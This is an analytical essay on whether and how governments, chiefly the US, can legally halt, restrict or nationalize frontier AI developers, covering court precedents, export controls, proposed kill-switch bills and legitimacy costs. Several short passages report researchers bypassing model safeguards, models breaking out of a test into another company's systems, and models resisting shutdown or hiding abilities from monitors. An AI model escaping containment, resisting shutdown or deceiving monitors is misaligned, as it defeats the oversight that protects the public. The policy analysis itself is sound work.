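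Compensation matters most for the strongest forms of control. In 1942 American officials ordered gold mines to close so that miners and machinery would move to metals the war effort needed more. The owners sued for compensation, but the Supreme Court refused it in 1958 because the government had never taken possession of the mines. The government did seize a coal mine in 1943 to prevent a strike, and the Court made it cover part of the mine's losses. Halting an AI model would therefore probably cost the government little in compensation, while taking over the company could cost its full market value. For OpenAI or Anthropic that is close to $1 trillion, more than half of what Congress approves in a year's regular spending bills. A president could seize the company first and let the courts set the price later, but Congress would not have agreed to pay it.

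### The steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons, and a few hours before the strike he ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The majority held that he could give such an order only if the Constitution or an act of Congress authorized it, and that neither did.

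Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote his own opinion, which later courts have relied on more than the majority's. He sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. The president acts with the approval of Congress. Presidential power is then at its greatest, and a court will rarely object.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight" where the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
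3. The president acts against the will of Congress. The action is then lawful only if the Constitution gives the president a power that Congress cannot limit.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labor disputes. It had also passed narrower seizure laws, but Truman had not met their conditions.

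Congress has passed no law on whether a president may halt the training of an AI model, so an order to do that today would probably fall in the second category. The government would risk losing in court but would have some chance of winning. Even a weak legal claim can let the government act for weeks before a court stops it. Truman lost the steel case, but 55 days passed between his order and the ruling, and the government held the mills for most of that time.

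### Emergency laws

Congress has given presidents well over a hundred special powers that they can use only after declaring a national emergency. Other statutes grant powers only after a declaration of a disaster or public health emergency, or a proclamation of war or the threat of war. Under the Communications Act, for example, a president who has proclaimed a threat of war can close or take over telephone and other wire networks, with compensation for the owners. Because the government can't use these powers in ordinary times, the law makes it easier to respond to a crisis than to prevent one.

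The need to declare an emergency is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a declaration doesn't usually require that anybody has been hurt. The main American law for economic emergencies, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat", and presidents have found such threats dozens of times. The limits on the powers are a bigger problem for anyone worried about AI. IEEPA covers only threats that come wholly or largely from abroad, and it mostly allows a president to block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It would be poorly suited to dealing with an American company that had lost control of its model inside the United States.

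Legislators can write emergency laws that allow earlier action. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations when an emergency "is about to occur", and the regulations can include taking property with or without compensation. But governments do not always use the powers they have. Even during the Covid-19 pandemic, British ministers chose not to use the act and relied on public health law and a new statute that Parliament passed within days.

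### The Defense Production Act

Americans who discuss a government takeover of AI developers often mention the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) describes how the law has grown from a limited wartime tool into a broad presidential power over the economy. Several parts of the law could apply to AI.

| What the government might want | Does the act allow it? |
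|---|---|
| To put its own orders for an AI service ahead of other customers' | Yes, if national defense requires it |
| To find out what a developer is training | Probably; President Biden used the act this way in 2023 |
| To let competitors cooperate on safety with some protection from antitrust law | Yes, for approved agreements that meet a defense need |
| To lend a developer money or buy its products | Yes |
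| To make a developer build a model it does not sell | Doubtful |
| To stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model | Not expressly |
| To seize the company | No; that part of the act lapsed in 1953 |

The act's purpose explains most of these answers. Congress wanted more tanks and aluminum, and gave presidents ways to get them. A government lawyer could argue that the act's power to allocate scarce materials and facilities lets a president keep chips away from a reckless developer, but that would be a novel reading.

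In February 2026 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, threatened to use the act to change Anthropic's terms of service. It instead designated the company a supply chain risk. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a blog post by jhallard, a former employee of a frontier AI developer, notes that the government's power to compel a new product is unclear even for masks and ventilators. That power is even less clear for a language model, because nobody can specify exactly what retraining should produce. The Commerce Department's rules under the act also normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who rejects its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on military use were among those terms.

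### Eighteen days in June

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a letter that Anthropic received from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026. From then on, the company needed a license before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell at short notice which users were American, so it switched off both models for everyone.

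According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), press reports traced the order to a warning from another American company. Researchers had reportedly bypassed the models' safeguards and could then use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

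The order reached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a private letter ten days after President Trump signed the executive order that made government review of new models voluntary. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that Amodei had called for a regular process of mandatory testing by qualified outsiders two days before the order came.

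On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department ended the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

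### Was access an export?

Lutnick relied on export-control law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it privately notify a company by letter that it needs a license for particular exports that might help foreign military intelligence. It had often sent chipmakers such letters about specific Chinese customers. But Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this application of the law unprecedented because it targeted the mere use of a model.

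The main objection is that using a model isn't an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if someone releases the technology. A person who types a question into Fable gets an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that the department did not already have that power.

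The government would probably reply that access can give the technology away. A competitor can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has complained about Chinese companies doing this. But as Harvard Law Review points out, a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is hard to see why the risk of slow, imperfect copying should make access to AI an export when it does not do so for other software.

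A second objection is that the order was far too broad. It applied even to Canadians, though the rule on military intelligence covers a list of countries that includes China and Russia. The government could answer that its other legal ground, on emerging technologies, isn't limited to that list. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on these grounds.

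It is also unclear whether an AI model is "technology" in the legal sense, which means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter didn't name one. Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers might qualify, since they could contain instructions for making something the law controls. That would also solve the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But the letter restricted the models and did not mention their answers.

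Finally, export law exempts software that a company has already made widely available. The government could reply that Anthropic had published nothing because it kept the weights private. But that reply is hard to reconcile with the government's main argument, that giving people access to Fable releases the model. By that argument, Anthropic had arguably released Fable to the public before the letter arrived.

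Rozenshtein, writing three days after the order, considered the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Harvard Law Review called the legal basis novel and uncertain, though it considered IEEPA an even weaker basis because that law protects "informational materials" from control. On 23 June a legal technology company with employees in Canada asked a federal court to cancel the order. The government withdrew it a week later, which removed the most pressing reason for a judge to decide whether it was legal.

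### Missing authority or elastic law?

In June 2026, American officials issued a directive suspending two AI models, although no statute clearly allowed them to suspend a dangerous model and neither had caused any known disaster. This is some evidence against the idea that states wait because they lack legal power. Months earlier, jhallard had argued that the exact wording of a law matters less than people think, because a sufficiently motivated government can change the rules or invoke emergency powers.

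That goes too far as a general claim. Truman was highly motivated in 1952, in the middle of a war, and he still had to give the steel mills back. He was also taking property, which courts protect more carefully than access to an online service. The steel companies fought him at once, whereas Anthropic complied within hours and a customer sued instead. A developer that depends on the government for licenses, contracts and goodwill may decide that winning in court isn't worth it. The directive also ended after 18 days, while the courts took 55 days to settle the steel case. The episode shows that officials can act on a doubtful legal basis for a few weeks if the company cooperates. It is much less certain that they could have kept the models off for a year.

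The missing law affected what officials could order. If they were worried about a flaw in the safeguards, nationality was a strange basis for the restriction, since an American criminal could exploit the flaw as easily as a foreign one. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, thought officials most likely focused on foreigners because they were using export control, the only legal tool immediately available. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that the shutdown hurt the people who use such models to defend computer networks. A law written for the purpose could have let the government restrict only the dangerous hacking functions.

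Export law also placed few requirements on the officials who used it. They did not have to publish their evidence, say what would end the order or tell the public that it existed. In the AI publication *Transformer*, a supporter of AI oversight called export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had (*Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*). Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's similar view that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

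Missing authority is therefore a weak explanation for a government's failure to do anything at all about AI, at least in the United States, but a better one for the lack of steady, well-aimed control. Even an agency with authority can be slow to act. Congress had instructed the Federal Aviation Administration to certify airport screening companies almost five years before the September 2001 attacks, and the agency had still not finished the rule when they happened.

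### Three bills

A legislature can avoid improvising in a crisis by deciding in advance what each official may do and which event will trigger that power. American banking law has done this since 1991. If a bank's capital falls to 2 percent of its assets or less, regulators generally have to take it over or find another solution within 90 days, and they can act without a new law or an emergency declaration.

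Three bills in Congress would create powers of this kind for AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into another company's systems. Lieu said the government needed "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is also bipartisan. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (summarized in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*) is older.

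| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act (emergency powers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Over $100 million of computing to develop, sold by a firm earning $500 million a year from it | Over 10^26 operations to train | Over 10^26 operations to train |
| Trigger | An incident has occurred | A developer wants to deploy a model | A model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
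| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Energy | Secretary of Commerce |
| What the official can order | Restrict access, stop the model or shut it down | Hand over code, data and weights for testing | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use |
| Time limit on an order | None | The whole program ends after 7 years unless renewed | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
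| Review | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | Ordinary lawsuits against an agency | Fast hearing; federal court once the order is final |
| Maximum or minimum fine | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | At least $1 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and prison for willful violations |

The three bills differ most in their triggers. The Kill Switch Act requires that something has already gone wrong, but not that anyone has been hurt. It would be enough for a model to interfere with a lawful shutdown or hide its abilities from a monitor, or for its unintended conduct to kill at least 10 people or do $100 million of damage. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act before anything had gone wrong, if a model posed a present or impending risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying over $1 billion of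 property in one incident. Under Hawley's bill, every model above the threshold would be tested, even without any sign of danger. Developers would have to take part in the tests, but the bill apparently doesn't require them to pass. The Energy Department would also have to draw up options for Congress for extreme cases, including nationalization. Neither of the other bills mentions a takeover, and Hawley's would not authorize one.

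The Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it, OpenAI's breach in summer 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during testing and deals with systems that a company offers to others, while the breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model. A government lawyer could argue that the bill defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the environment stopped being controlled when the models got out. Fixing the text would be better than relying on that argument. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, so it could have applied if the danger was great enough.

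The bill's emergency powers might also have covered the flaw in Fable's safeguards, if the Commerce Secretary had judged that it could soon lead to a catastrophe. The Secretary would have had to describe the danger, state what would end the order and notify Congress within three days. In an expedited hearing, the government would have had to show adequate evidence. But a first, provisional order can last 45 days, and until the Secretary issues a final order, courts may hear only constitutional challenges to it. An order as short as the one in June could end before a court could review its evidence.

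The FRONTIER Act also has an exclusivity clause. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's own procedure. In Jackson's terms, any other order on that ground would move from the second category to the third. The clause would be a real limit, but officials could try to avoid it by citing a different reason, such as espionage.

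None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. LegisLetter lists no action on Hawley's bill after its referral to a Senate committee in September 2025. The Kill Switch Act was with the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu, newly elected to the fourth-ranking post in the House Democratic leadership, wanted it passed before the end of the year. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the act's sponsors, had pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. That month, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

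Part of the disagreement is about state laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting, which would affect California's SB 53. On 19 November Trahan's office published a revised outline that would let stricter state laws stand, but no new bill text had followed a week later. All three bills expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

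### An incident regime

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, handles the trigger differently in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Under this proposal, each developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, which is a structured argument that the model doesn't pose a serious threat, with evidence for each claim. One claim might be that the model can't help a programmer with no security training find and exploit software flaws.

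An incident is then any event that weakens one of the claims. If such a programmer finds a serious flaw with the model's help, the developer must report it to a government agency within 24 hours, even if no attack follows. The Kill Switch Act allows 15 days. The agency can coordinate an emergency response, examine the model to find the cause, and require all relevant developers to fix the same weakness. Ortega borrowed these elements from American rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research, where near misses are also reported.

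This trigger improves on a fixed list of disasters because it changes with each model. The reported way around Fable's safeguards would have counted as an incident if Anthropic's case had claimed that the safeguards worked. The agency would have received the evidence through a regular channel, and other developers might have had to check for the same flaw. But Ortega's regime covers only models that the public can use, so it would have missed OpenAI's July breach unless the government had extended it to internal models.

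### Triggers that fail

Any trigger written in advance can be gamed. Under Ortega's proposal, a developer could write claims so vague that almost no event would weaken them, so the agency would need the power to reject a bad case. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could describe a risky project as structured testing. Officials can also avoid a trigger. Under the bill, the Secretary "may" give an order after determining that an incident has occurred, and a Secretary who doesn't want to act can decline to make that determination. A trigger for AI models that hide their abilities would also miss any model that hides them well enough.

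Triggers also go out of date. Hawley's bill and the FRONTIER Act both use SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, and Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less computing than that to train. Under the FRONTIER Act, regulators could raise this threshold but not lower it, though they would need to lower it if better algorithms keep making smaller training runs more powerful. Under Hawley's bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would need a joint resolution of Congress, according to Biometric Update. The Kill Switch Act does better, because it requires the Homeland Security Department to update its definitions every year. Without those updates, its $100 million test would also go out of date. If the price of computing halved, a training run that cost $150 million would cost $75 million and fall outside the law.

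A precise trigger can miss the danger. Silicon Valley Bank was well above the capital thresholds shortly before it failed in March 2023, because the official measure left out most of the losses on its bonds. Regulators still took it over within two days of the start of the run, because the law also let them act when a bank could not pay its depositors. An AI law could likewise combine a few exact triggers that are hard to ignore with a broader one that relies on judgment.

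### Standing powers and abuse

Emergency powers with broader triggers are easier to abuse. Jackson wrote in the steel case that the framers of the Constitution probably suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies." After the June order, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, asked whether the government now had a kill switch it could use whenever anyone reported a vulnerability. All software has vulnerabilities, so a hostile official could always find a reason to use it. Just Security reported speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which it had already designated a supply chain risk in February.

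This is a serious objection to the Kill Switch Act in its present form. Its orders have no expiry date, an appeal to the Secretary does not suspend them, and the company loses that appeal if the Secretary fails to answer within five days. A "loss-of-control scenario" could include any case in which a model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, which ordinary software agents do fairly often. The requirement that an order be proportionate helps, but a court might take months to enforce it.

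The objection is weaker against the general idea of writing powers in advance, because refusing to write them did not prevent the June order. Just Security warned that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department might have no option but to keep issuing private, one-off directives. A company facing a hostile official would probably be safer under a law that requires orders to be published, sets deadlines and puts the burden of proof on the government than under a stretched reading of export law. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to such a law, and it would be better if it let a judge review the first order within days. But a clear statute would also remove some of the company's protection, because it would put the government in Jackson's first category, where its orders are hardest to overturn.

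## Legitimacy costs of taking control

A legitimacy cost is the consent or trust a government loses when it takes power that people think it has no good reason to hold. Even if Congress gave officials clear power to stop an AI model, using it could badly damage public trust in them. People may obey grudgingly, stop believing official warnings, or vote for someone who promises to undo the control. Officials who expect this may prefer to wait for a disaster that makes the reason for control obvious.

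### Legality and legitimacy

The public can find a safety rule intolerable even when it is lawful. Under a 1966 law, American regulators could set safety standards for new cars. For the 1974 models, they effectively required an interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled their seat belts. More than 50,000 people had died on American roads in 1973, so the regulators had a good reason. But drivers hated the device, and even a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting. Little more than a year after the rule took effect, Congress banned regulators from requiring interlocks.

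Britain had the opposite experience in the pandemic. On 23 March 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told people they must stay at home. This became a legal duty in England three days later, when the regulations came into force. More than nine in ten people supported the instruction in a YouGov poll.

### How a crisis lowers the cost

By the time Johnson spoke, the British public had spent weeks watching Italian hospitals fill up. Before a crisis, officials who want a new power have to ask people to trust a forecast and to trust that it is the real motive. A crisis gives people a reason they can see for themselves, but it does much less to settle doubts about motive, and it doesn't show that the new power will work.

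People may also doubt that the government will give the power back. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew largely through a ratchet. In a crisis, the public demands action and officials take new powers. They hide much of the cost by issuing orders, such as conscription and price controls, instead of raising taxes. After the crisis, they give up only some of these powers. Agencies and businesses that benefit defend the rest, courts have accepted new precedents, and voters have got used to a larger government.

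The US federal government took over the railroads in December 1917, during the First World War, and returned them to their owners in March 1920. But the law that returned them also gave regulators much more power over fares, mergers and the railroads' finances than they had before the war.

A common criticism is that governments also grew where the crises were milder. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, yet by the 1980s its public spending was more than half of national output, a far larger share than in the United States. Crises may therefore have affected when governments grew more than how large they became. This seriously weakens any claim that crises explain the size of government, but it does less damage to Higgs's claim about authority, which he considered more important than spending. Governments do sometimes lose authority they gained in a crisis, as when Congress let the Defense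 Production Act's seizure powers lapse in 1953.

If Higgs is even partly right, people have a reason to resist a new power during a crisis, when it looks most justified.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

After Hiroshima, few Americans doubted that their government had a good reason to control atomic energy. But the US Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the wartime bomb program in 1947, still failed on safety.

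The Atomic Energy Commission owned the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State. In December 1949 its contractors deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine there, in an experiment meant to help the military detect Soviet plutonium production. That was hundreds of times as much as escaped at Three Mile Island. The people living downwind did not find out until 1986.

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission also had to promote civilian nuclear power while regulating its safety. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, emergency cooling water did not reach a model reactor core as it was supposed to. The commission adopted interim standards and went on licensing reactors. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of its own experts testified that they doubted the standards. Tests on a larger reactor after the hearings suggested that the cooling systems worked better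 than the critics had feared. Congress abolished the commission in a 1974 law, which gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion to a separate agency.

The record is worst where government control was strongest. The Atomic Energy Commission ran Hanford in secret with no outside regulator, whereas the civilian reactors it licensed never killed a member of the public. Splitting the agency did not solve everything. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island melted down, and the presidential commission that investigated found traces of the old agency's inclination to promote nuclear power at the new regulator. A private company with no regulator might have done worse than the Atomic Energy Commission, but anyone who wants the government to own AI laboratories for safety's sake should explain who would inspect them.

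### Thierer's case against government control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued in 2026 against both government ownership of AI, which he calls "hard" nationalization, and a "soft" version in which the government takes shares or part of the profits. He expects officials with a stake in AI companies to choose which companies and technical approaches survive. The companies would then compete for political favor more than for customers, and the United States would lose the dynamism that put it ahead of China.

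Thierer's main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter put in charge of the board, concluded that it protected existing airlines so thoroughly that it should be abolished. For a recent example, Thierer cites the special share in U.S. Steel that the government obtained in 2025 and used to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant.

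He worries most about government pressure on speech. The head of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war. An official with similar influence over an AI company could press it to change its models' answers about politics.

The airline example also suggests the best reply. When Congress ended control over routes and fares, it left safety with the Federal Aviation Administration, which continued to certify aircraft and could still ground them. Flying became cheaper, and the rate of fatal accidents kept falling. A government can therefore keep strict control over safety without deciding which companies prosper. Thierer may agree with some of this, since he would accept "generally applicable regulations". But he also treats licensing and lengthy reviews as part of the nationalization he opposes. He could fairly answer that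 aviation regulators had decades of crashes to learn from, and that AI regulators, with less evidence, would have more room for favoritism.

Another reply is that public ownership would make AI more democratic. The Nation (2026) argued that shareholder votes and board seats would let public officials steer AI companies. This does little to answer Thierer, because the administration in power would control those votes, even if it wanted to punish its critics.

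### Secret rules

In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable AI models before release. It showed the framework to selected companies and kept it from the public.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner objects that the president now decides who may release a model and who gets early access to it, without explicit authority from Congress and almost entirely in secret. The administration could, for instance, name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. It could also approve a model from a company in which the president's family had invested and hold back a competitor's. Conner does not object to the government restricting a dangerous model. He allows that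 the June 2026 directive "may have been legitimate", and that another administration might have done the same.

Conner offers no evidence that either of these hypothetical abuses has happened, but secrecy would make them hard to detect, which is itself a good reason for distrust. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on AI models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Such a law would also address many of Thierer's worries about favoritism.

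On 9 September, 28 organizations asked President Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepts that national security might justify withholding some parts, but calls for the standards and the structure of the process to be public. It warns that secrecy will probably lead to "a loss of public trust", which is a legitimacy cost. The signers included the Center for American Progress and the R Street Institute, which disagree on many other issues.

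The letter also argues that a framework known only to the largest companies helps them against their competitors. Small developers can't easily prepare for a review if they haven't seen its standards. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued four federal offices on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, seeking the framework, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis for the process. The government answered on 30 October that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was the seven-page framework, for which the government cited exemptions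 covering classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal discussions. Parts of the framework may well be sensitive, since a list of the hacking tests a model must pass could help someone prepare a model to pass them, but it is much harder to see why the government can't disclose which law it is relying on.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Suspicion about the review process owes a lot to an earlier dispute. Anthropic let the Defense Department use its Claude models but prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) gives the sequence that followed:

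| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth demands that Anthropic accept the new terms by 27 February |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally finds that Claude is a significant supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The department orders Anthropic's products removed within 180 days |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court upholds the exclusion by two votes to one |

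The exclusion relied on a procurement law that Congress wrote to protect government supply chains from security threats. Hegseth applied it to an American company less than a week after the company refused his terms. Critics see this as retaliation, and the timing supports both that view and a more specific fear that officials will use security powers to remove a company's own safety limits.

The government has a reasonable defense. An army doesn't want to depend on a supplier that can forbid some of its operations, and any customer may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes. The appeals court's majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk covered by the law. But people can accept the ruling that the exclusion was lawful and still believe that the department wanted to punish Anthropic.

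The dispute seems to have damaged trust in later decisions. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, Conner thought the action might have been justified, but he cited the administration's "bad blood" with the company as a reason not to give the government the benefit of the doubt. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, also cites retaliation against AI companies when explaining why Protect Democracy sued. Both groups often criticize the president and might have objected anyway. Still, their reactions are what one would expect if using a power for a doubtful reason makes it harder for a government to persuade people later, when it has a better reason.

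### Forty companies

Federal shareholdings are hard to reconcile with the idea that legitimacy costs restrain governments. *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism* (Lincicome, 2026) reports direct federal stakes in 12 companies in February, and *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* (DeHaven, 2026) reports 40 by October. In the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, the government bought shares in failing banks and carmakers and later sold them. The new stakes are in industries the government considers strategic, such as chips, minerals and nuclear energy, and *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) describes them as "bids for control, without an exit strategy".

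That description fits some of the stakes better than others. The largest is 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, which the government bought in August 2025 for $8.9 billion, much of it from grants it had already promised the company. According to Fortune (2026), the government got no board seat and no right to inside information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. On paper, this is hardly state control. By contrast, the government has already used its U.S. Steel share to overrule the company.

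A passive stake can still reflect pressure. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, but a hostile government could reduce that to $80 billion. Its owners would be better off giving the government a tenth of the company in exchange for being left alone, since they would keep $90 billion. *Equity as Tribute*, an economics paper, argues along these lines that we can't tell from owners' consent whether they benefit. Shortly before the Intel deal, Trump called for the company's chief executive to resign. Neither his demand nor Intel's agreement proves whether the company gave in to a threat.

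Americans' views on such stakes depend heavily on the reason a pollster gives. In August 2025, Napolitan News Service (2025) found that 56 percent thought it inappropriate for the government to take a significant stake in a private company, but 43 percent of the same sample favored the Intel deal and 38 percent opposed it. In another poll that month, reported by The Washington Times (2025), 62 percent supported stakes in companies that are part of national security and receive taxpayers' money. Nearly a year later, almost half of Americans called partial government ownership a bad idea, according to International Business Times' *Trump Administration Is Taking Ownership In Private Companies* (2026). But in a 2026 survey described in The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*, 69 percent supported requiring AI companies to give half their stock to a public fund.

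Legitimacy costs do not appear to be the main restraint on governments, since unpopular controls have come before popular ones. Most adults in September's Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards for AI, but Congress has not passed any. The administration bought stakes in 40 companies even though a large part of the public disliked the idea. It needed no new law, and the companies agreed.

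Public support for a control seems to depend more on how directly people feel it than on whether its stated aim is safety. The evidence does not suggest that people are especially suspicious of controls presented as safety measures. The seat-belt interlock annoyed millions of drivers every morning, while the government's stake in Intel required nothing of ordinary Americans. AI safety standards would mostly burden a few large developers, so they should do fairly little damage to the government's legitimacy, though support could fall if they made a popular product worse.

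Legitimacy may have more influence on the form control takes. Trump's executive order of 2 June stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing, and the administration has since relied on requests that companies find hard to refuse. Officials may have wanted the benefits of control without having to defend it in public. But the president's dislike of regulation and the lack of a suitable law would also explain the choice, so this is only suggestive evidence that concern about legitimacy shaped it. A forced takeover of OpenAI or Anthropic would be a much better test, because the owners would object and the public would notice.

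## Cases in which states acted before a disaster

If the five obstacles make governments wait, a government that acts early should have faced weaker ones than usual. If an obstacle was clearly present when a government acted, it can't be enough on its own to cause delay. Three technologies that governments controlled early, and the European Union's and China's AI rules, allow a rough check on both points.

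### Atomic energy, 1946

When President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, nobody had yet produced useful electricity from a reactor. A small experimental reactor in Idaho first did so in December 1951, lighting four bulbs, and the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened six years later.

Legislators acknowledged in the opening section of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) that the effects of civilian atomic energy "cannot now be determined" and that the law would need revising from time to time.

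Congress created a state monopoly anyway. The new Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissionable material in the country, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that could release a lot of energy through a chain reaction. Only the commission could own plants capable of making such material, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Hospitals and universities could use the commission's material in amounts too small for a weapon, but the commission had to take it back from anyone who ignored its safety standards. Private companies could still own uranium ore, but they needed a license to sell or export it once it was mined.

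In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors under license, but the government still owned the fuel inside them. It gave up that automatic ownership on 26 August 1964, according to notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile. Its monopoly on the material had lasted 18 years, and licensing continues today.

Several of the usual obstacles were missing in 1946. After Hiroshima, people were already paying attention to the issue. There was hardly any industry to object, because the government had paid for the wartime plants and owned them, while companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide had run them under contract. Congress promised to compensate private owners of fissionable material, which was easy because there were so few. Strictly speaking, this wasn't a takeover, since private owners had not been running anything that the government took. Congress argued mainly over whether the army or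 civilians should be in charge.

Uncertainty also mattered less than the opening section suggests. Bombs and civilian reactors used the same material, and everybody knew what a bomb could do to a city. Congress could control the material because of that danger and deal later with the reactors' effects on the economy, which nobody yet knew.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a weak example of a government acting on a danger before it has hurt anyone. It counts as pre-crisis control only because the atomic bombs had killed people in Japan and not in the United States. Early control also didn't guarantee good control, since the Atomic Energy Commission secretly released radiation at Hanford three years later.

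### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1978

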